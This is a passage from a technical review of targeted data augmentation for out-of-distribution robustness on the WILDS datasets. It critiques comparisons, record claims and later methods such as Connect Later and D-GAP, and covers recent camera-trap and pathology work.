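The augmentations helped CLIP much less than they helped the smaller models. On iWildCam, switching from the ResNet-50 to CLIP without augmentation added 13.3 points, about twice what Copy-Paste had added to the ResNet-50. On Camelyon17, CLIP without augmentation also beat the DenseNet-121 with augmentation. A developer who can use either a larger model or a targeted augmentation, but not both, should therefore probably start with the larger model.

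Stain Color Jitter still helped on Camelyon17. The unaugmented CLIP model was only four points short of perfect accuracy on the new hospital, and the augmentation removed more than a quarter of its errors there. In-domain accuracy stayed almost the same (99.5% and 99.4%), so the remaining weakness was specific to the new hospital.

### Was the comparison fair?

The targeted augmentations use information that most of the baselines do not. Copy-Paste needs outlines of the animals for iWildCam, and region labels and boxes around the calls for BirdCalls. The outlines took little effort because software drew them, but the boxes required experts. This information is needed only for training, and the finished model works on unannotated photographs and recordings.

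This is acceptable for the paper's main argument, which is that outside knowledge makes the problem easier. But the comparison with RandAugment or IRM cannot show that targeted augmentation makes better use of the same information. The habitat experiment is fairer because both versions of Copy-Paste use the same outlines or boxes, and the advantage there is 1.8 or 4.1 points.

Gao and colleagues also did not compare their BirdCalls results with an obvious alternative, which is to rule out species that do not occur in the microphone's region. A developer normally knows where a microphone is, so could apply this rule without changing the training data. It is unclear how much of the 4.1 points the rule would provide.

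On Camelyon17, the margin over the best baseline is 15.2 points, but it falls to 8.5 against the 82.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for a general-purpose augmentation. Scores on this dataset are unusually unstable. The standard error of 2.6 for unaugmented training implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 12 points.

The augmentations were mostly not new. Gao and colleagues took the stain jitter from Tellez and colleagues, and they note that Beery and colleagues had already pasted animals onto other backgrounds in 2020, in a smaller dataset with a single habitat. The large gain on Camelyon17 is therefore evidence that an existing technique works well. It also supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the technique works, but less directly than the habitat experiments do.

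### Was 90.5% a record?

Gao and colleagues describe their scores on iWildCam and Camelyon17 as new records for the WILDS benchmark. The iWildCam claim makes sense only for models of ordinary size, since their own CLIP model scored higher without augmentation. The Camelyon17 claim was wrong, because Robey, Pappas and Hassani had already reported 94.8% in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021).

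Their method first trains a network on images from the training hospitals to separate an image's content from its style. Given a patch and a random style, the network produces the same cells in different colours. The method then trains a classifier, requiring it to make nearly the same predictions for differently styled versions of a patch. It increases the penalty for disagreement whenever the predictions differ too much.

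The two set-ups match in the main respects. Both groups used a DenseNet-121 and selected models on a validation hospital that was in neither the training nor the test data. The maintainers of WILDS say that the benchmark's 2021 update did not change the labelled data or the measures, so scores from before and after it are comparable. The set-ups differ in details such as the batch size (200 images for Robey and colleagues, 168 for Gao and colleagues) and the number of runs (10 and 20), but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 4.3 points.

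The scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard are closer but in the same order. *Self-supervised Vision Transformer are Scalable Generative Models for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists them as 93.3% for Model-Based Domain Generalization and 92.1% for targeted augmentation, both with a DenseNet-121. Some researchers treat both methods separately from general-purpose ones. *Feature contamination* (2024), for instance, leaves them out of its comparison because they use augmentations designed for the task. Among methods without such augmentations, 90.5% was a very high score, and Gao and colleagues may have had that comparison in mind.

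Gao and colleagues cite Robey and colleagues but leave out the score. They group the method with those that learn to modify all domain-dependent features, which their theory says should lose valuable information. The method's success on Camelyon17 probably means that the learned styles changed little besides the stain. Robey and colleagues attribute the result to the network's ability to vary colour and brightness, and the cell patterns stay the same in their sample images. The method therefore seems to have worked as a targeted augmentation.

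It also did so without anyone specifying that stain colour was spurious, which suggests that outside knowledge is not always necessary. But the approach may not transfer well to other problems. On satellite images, where colour probably accounts for less of the difference between domains, the same method reached 52.3%, only one point more than unaugmented training.

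## Has the idea held up since 2023?

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) tested targeted augmentation again and combined it with pretraining, in which a model first trains on a large collection of unlabelled data. Xie had co-written WILDS and its 2021 extension with Koh, Sagawa and Gao.

Qu and Xie trained 15 models on iWildCam with Copy-Paste (Same Y), and the average OOD score was 36.1, close to the original 36.5. This is a useful check because the original average came from only five runs. For Camelyon17, they seem to have reused the original results rather than run a second test, including the 90.5% they report for Stain Color Jitter. Their averages for both unaugmented and targeted training match those of Gao and colleagues to the decimal. Their confidence intervals for these scores are also too narrow, apparently because they treated the original standard errors as standard deviations.

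### A recipe for designing augmentations

Qu and Xie worked on domain adaptation, so they could use unlabelled target data to see how the new domains differ. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a feature *z* that differs between the training and target data and that one can measure for every example.
2. Estimate which new values *z′* the training examples should receive in order to resemble the target data.
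3. Build a transformation that changes an example's feature from *z* to *z′*. This step relies on expert knowledge.
4. For each training example, draw a value of *z′* at random and apply the transformation.

If $q(z' \mid z)$ is the distribution from step 2 and $T(x' \mid x, z')$ the transformation from step 3, the chance of turning an example *x* into *x′* is

$$A(x' \mid x) = \sum_{z'} q(z' \mid z)\,T(x' \mid x, z')$$

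Their main example comes from astronomy, where a model has to classify objects, such as types of supernova, from their brightness over time at several wavelengths. Experts have labelled only bright, nearby objects because follow-up observations of distant ones cost too much, but most of the objects a telescope records may be faint and distant. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth, so distant objects look redder and seem to change more slowly. The feature *z* is redshift, which measures this stretching.

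The program draws a new redshift between 0.95*z* and the smaller of 1.5(1 + *z*) − 1 and 5*z*, where *z* is the object's original redshift. For instance, an object at redshift 0.2 moves to between 0.19 and 0.8. The program fits a smooth statistical model to the object's brightness, stretches the times and wavelengths to match the new redshift, samples new measurements, and rescales their brightness.

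This example doesn't quite fit the 2023 definition of a targeted augmentation. Redshift is probably not a spurious feature, because telescopes can detect bright kinds of object farther away than faint kinds, so distance is some evidence of an object's type. In a related task, the model predicts the redshift itself, so the label has to change along with the input. The recipe is meant to make the training data look like the target data, whether or not the feature is misleading.

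### Does pretraining make targeted augmentation unnecessary?

For the photographs and slides, Qu and Xie used contrastive pretraining. This method makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image with generic augmentations, then trains the model to give copies of the same image similar internal features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. For the astronomy tasks, they pretrained the model to fill in hidden measurements. They then fine-tuned each model on the labelled training data, with or without a targeted augmentation.

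| Task and OOD measure | Neither | Pretraining only | Targeted augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 94.9 |
| Astronomical objects, accuracy (%) | 61.3 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 79.9 |
| Redshift, error (lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.286 | 0.247 |

Combining pretraining with targeted augmentation gave the best average on every task, but pretraining's effect on the augmentation's gain varied by task. On Camelyon17 the gain fell from 25.3 points to 3.5, though that still removed about 40% of the errors left after pretraining. On iWildCam the gain was 5.7 points with or without pretraining, and on the astronomical objects it rose from 6.3 points to 12.1.

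So a developer with plenty of unlabelled slides could skip the stain augmentation and lose fairly little. On the other tasks, pretraining was no substitute for targeted augmentation. On iWildCam it may have added nothing to it, because the difference between 36.1 and 36.9 is within the uncertainty.

Qu and Xie explain the contrast between the two WILDS datasets by "connectivity", which is how easily generic augmentations make two groups of images look alike. They measure it by the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two groups' augmented images apart. Shen and colleagues, including Xie and Liang, had earlier shown in a simplified model that pretraining transfers between domains when images that share only a class and images that share only a domain are both better connected than images that share neither.

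Camelyon17 meets both conditions. iWildCam fails the second, because connectivity was 0.071 between different species at the same camera and 0.076 between different species at different cameras. The model may then learn to separate species at each camera without learning that zebras at different cameras are the same species. Copy-Paste links zebras across cameras by putting the same zebra in front of each camera's background.

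This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The condition fails on iWildCam by only 0.005, in an average over 15 pairs of groups. The two tests also used different kinds of pretraining data. The Camelyon17 model was pretrained on unlabelled tissue slides, but the iWildCam model was pretrained on ImageNet rather than camera-trap photographs. Gao and colleagues' unaugmented network, which scored 30.2, also started from ImageNet. The small gain on iWildCam may therefore show only that the two ways of pretraining on ImageNet work about equally well.

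Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report measurements that raise a further doubt in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*. They compare augmentations by dividing the connectivity in each of Shen's conditions by the connectivity of images that differ in both class and domain. Higher ratios should predict higher OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, both ratios are higher without augmentation (7.5 and 94.5) than with Stain Color Jitter (7.25 and 29.0), yet the stain augmentation raises accuracy by 25 points. The ratios are unreliable here because the denominators are tiny, at 0.002 and 0.004.

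In the astronomy experiments without pretraining, the redshift augmentation raised OOD accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5% but lowered in-domain accuracy from 71.6% to 68.8%. Qu and Xie attribute the drop to the strength of the augmentation. A developer who mostly cares about nearby objects might then do better without it. However, a separate comparison in the same paper reports 77.9% in-domain accuracy for what seems to be the same training procedure, which would be a gain of about six points. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so it is unclear whether the augmentation really lowers in-domain accuracy.

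Qu and Xie also repeated the iWildCam test with CLIP. Copy-Paste raised the OOD score from 42.8 to 44.2, a slightly smaller gain than Gao and colleagues had found. When Qu and Xie trained the same large network from scratch, it scored 7.8 without Copy-Paste and 8.4 with it, so targeted augmentation does not replace pretraining in a network of that size.

### Can software replace the expert?

The main practical objection to targeted augmentations is that someone has to design a new one for every problem. Several researchers have tried to automate part of the design.

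*ContriMix* (Nguyen, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) automated the idea for tissue slides. As in the method of Robey and colleagues, a network learns to separate an image's content from attributes such as stain colour. It then makes new training images by combining the content of one slide with the attributes of another. ContriMix does not need hospital labels, so it can also learn from slides of unknown origin. Nguyen and colleagues report that it outperformed competing methods on Camelyon17. The new images keep robust features such as cell shape if the network treats them as content, which seems likely for stained tissue but less certain for the background of a photograph.

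The 2025 method of Wang and colleagues, Frequency-Pixel Connect, is meant to work on any kind of image. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly determine an image's general appearance, such as its colour and contrast, while phases carry most of the information about outlines. To alter a training image, the program does the following:

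1. Pick a second image from another domain.
2. Mix some of the two images' amplitudes, and combine the result with the phases of the original.
3. Separately, overlay the second image on the original, giving it a weight of $\lambda_1$.
4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3, giving the overlay a weight of $\lambda_2$.

The second image therefore appears faintly in the final picture, with a weight of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, or 16% if both weights are 0.4. The overlay restores detail that the amplitude mixing blurs, but overlaying alone lowered OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 from 91.4% to 69.8%.

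The same four researchers refined the method six months later in *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *D-GAP* calculates how strongly the model's error depends on each amplitude, then mixes the most influential amplitudes most heavily, to disrupt whatever the model relies on too much. Each training step takes nearly four times as long as it does without augmentation.

| Method, OOD score | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
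|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, no augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| Hand-designed (Gao and colleagues) | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |
| Hand-designed, with pretraining (Connect Later) | 36.9 | 94.9 | – |
| Frequency-Pixel Connect | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 |

Both automatic methods start from pretrained models, as does Connect Later, so Connect Later is the fairest comparison on the two WILDS datasets. They did no better than it on iWildCam and about 1.5 points better on Camelyon17. On BirdCalls, D-GAP beat the original hand-designed augmentation by 2.9 points. The automatic methods have roughly matched expert design on these three datasets, and sometimes exceeded it.

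The gradient calculation accounts for little of this on two of the three datasets. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that mixes only low frequencies, the scores were 36.0, 96.1 and 38.4. A developer could probably use the fixed rule on photographs and slides.

On these three datasets, the second image always comes from another training domain, although Wang and colleagues present their methods as domain adaptation. On other datasets, it can come from the target domain. In Galaxy10, for example, all the labelled galaxies come from a single telescope, and the program mixes in unlabelled test images. D-GAP raised accuracy on that dataset from 54.3% to 83.4%. Pretraining on unlabelled data also improved the Camelyon17 scores.

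Neither method has a rule for protecting robust features. The program may mix a savanna photograph with one from a rainforest, and an amplitude can have a large effect on the model's error whether it is misleading or useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high gradient does not identify spurious features, and that their method may slightly disturb features that predict the label. They did find that the most influential frequencies overlap more between different classes in one domain than between different domains in one class. On Galaxy10, however, the difference was small (0.555 versus 0.545 for the top tenth of frequencies). Even a large difference would show only that these frequencies depend on the domain, which is also true of robust features such as habitat.

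D-GAP probably did so well on iWildCam anyway because its mixing is mild. The original phases and most of the original pixels remain, so a savanna still looks like a savanna. Gao and colleagues had also found that most of the benefit of Copy-Paste remained when they ignored habitat. An easy test of whether D-GAP is losing useful information would be to restrict the second image to cameras that have recorded the same species.

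### Camera traps and pathology in 2025–26

Recent papers on these tasks often leave targeted augmentation out of their comparisons. For example, in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) suppress the parts of a model's internal features that reveal the domain. Their best scores are 33.1 on iWildCam and 86.6% on Camelyon17. They describe these results as better than those of existing top methods, but compare them mainly with methods such as IRM and group DRO. Stain Color Jitter had reached 90.5% on Camelyon17 three years earlier with the same type of network, also trained from scratch.

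*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) supports the 2023 paper's argument against full invariance, although it does not cite that paper. It proves that if a model's features must look the same in every domain for a given label, adding more domains can only reduce what the best such features reveal about the label. Its method therefore aligns features only within groups of domains that the model learns to form. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, aligning all the domains lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1%, while the selective method raised it to 90.9%. On TerraIncognita, a camera-trap benchmark from the American Southwest, the selective method reached 49.3%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training of a different network.

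Large pretrained models have not solved the camera-trap problem either. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, added a small trainable layer to CLIP and trained it on photographs from the Serengeti. The resulting model scored 84.8% on other Serengeti photographs but only 16.2% at a set of American locations, where CLIP without the extra training scored 34.7%. Much of this drop is due to the American animals being mostly different species from those in the training set, rather than to the change in backgrounds.

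Their test of models trained on the American photographs is a better guide to the ordinary shift between cameras. The best model, a fine-tuned version of CLIP called WildCLIP, scored 91.7% at locations similar to those in training and 84.5% at different ones. This seven-point gap is much smaller than the one in the Serengeti test but still large enough to matter for a wildlife survey. Santamaria and colleagues try to close such gaps by adding text descriptions of the animal to the image features, not by changing backgrounds.

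In pathology, ordinary training still generalizes as poorly to new hospitals as it did in 2023. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes a standard DenseNet-121 trained on Camelyon17 with random flips as the augmentation. The model scored 96.6% in-domain, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals.

Many pathologists now work with foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many slides, but the hospital a slide comes from still affects these models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that all strongly encode the medical centre. Their features predicted the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When the models misclassified an image, they tended to confuse it with images of other classes from the same centre, much as a model might associate a fallen log with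 zebras.

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy can also change at a new hospital. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested this for eight models, using all 20 combinations of training at one of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and testing at another. More labelled examples from the training hospital generally improved the match at the test hospital. But on harder transfers, where the tissue and the definition of the label also changed, more labels often made it worse. Gao and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether their augmentations improve the match.

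The recent work closest in spirit to targeted augmentation is *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and staining while preserving biological information. They measured success with a robustness index, which is high when images with similar internal features share a tissue or cancer type and not just a medical centre. The models' average index rose from about 0.52 to 0.81 on Camelyon images from five centres, none of which had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

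The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, also rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Because Filiot and colleagues changed the foundation model itself, a hospital could build a classifier on top of it without designing its own stain augmentation. But the index does not measure accuracy at a new hospital, so these results cannot show whether such a classifier would beat the 97.1% that Gao and colleagues obtained on Camelyon17 with CLIP and Stain Color Jitter.
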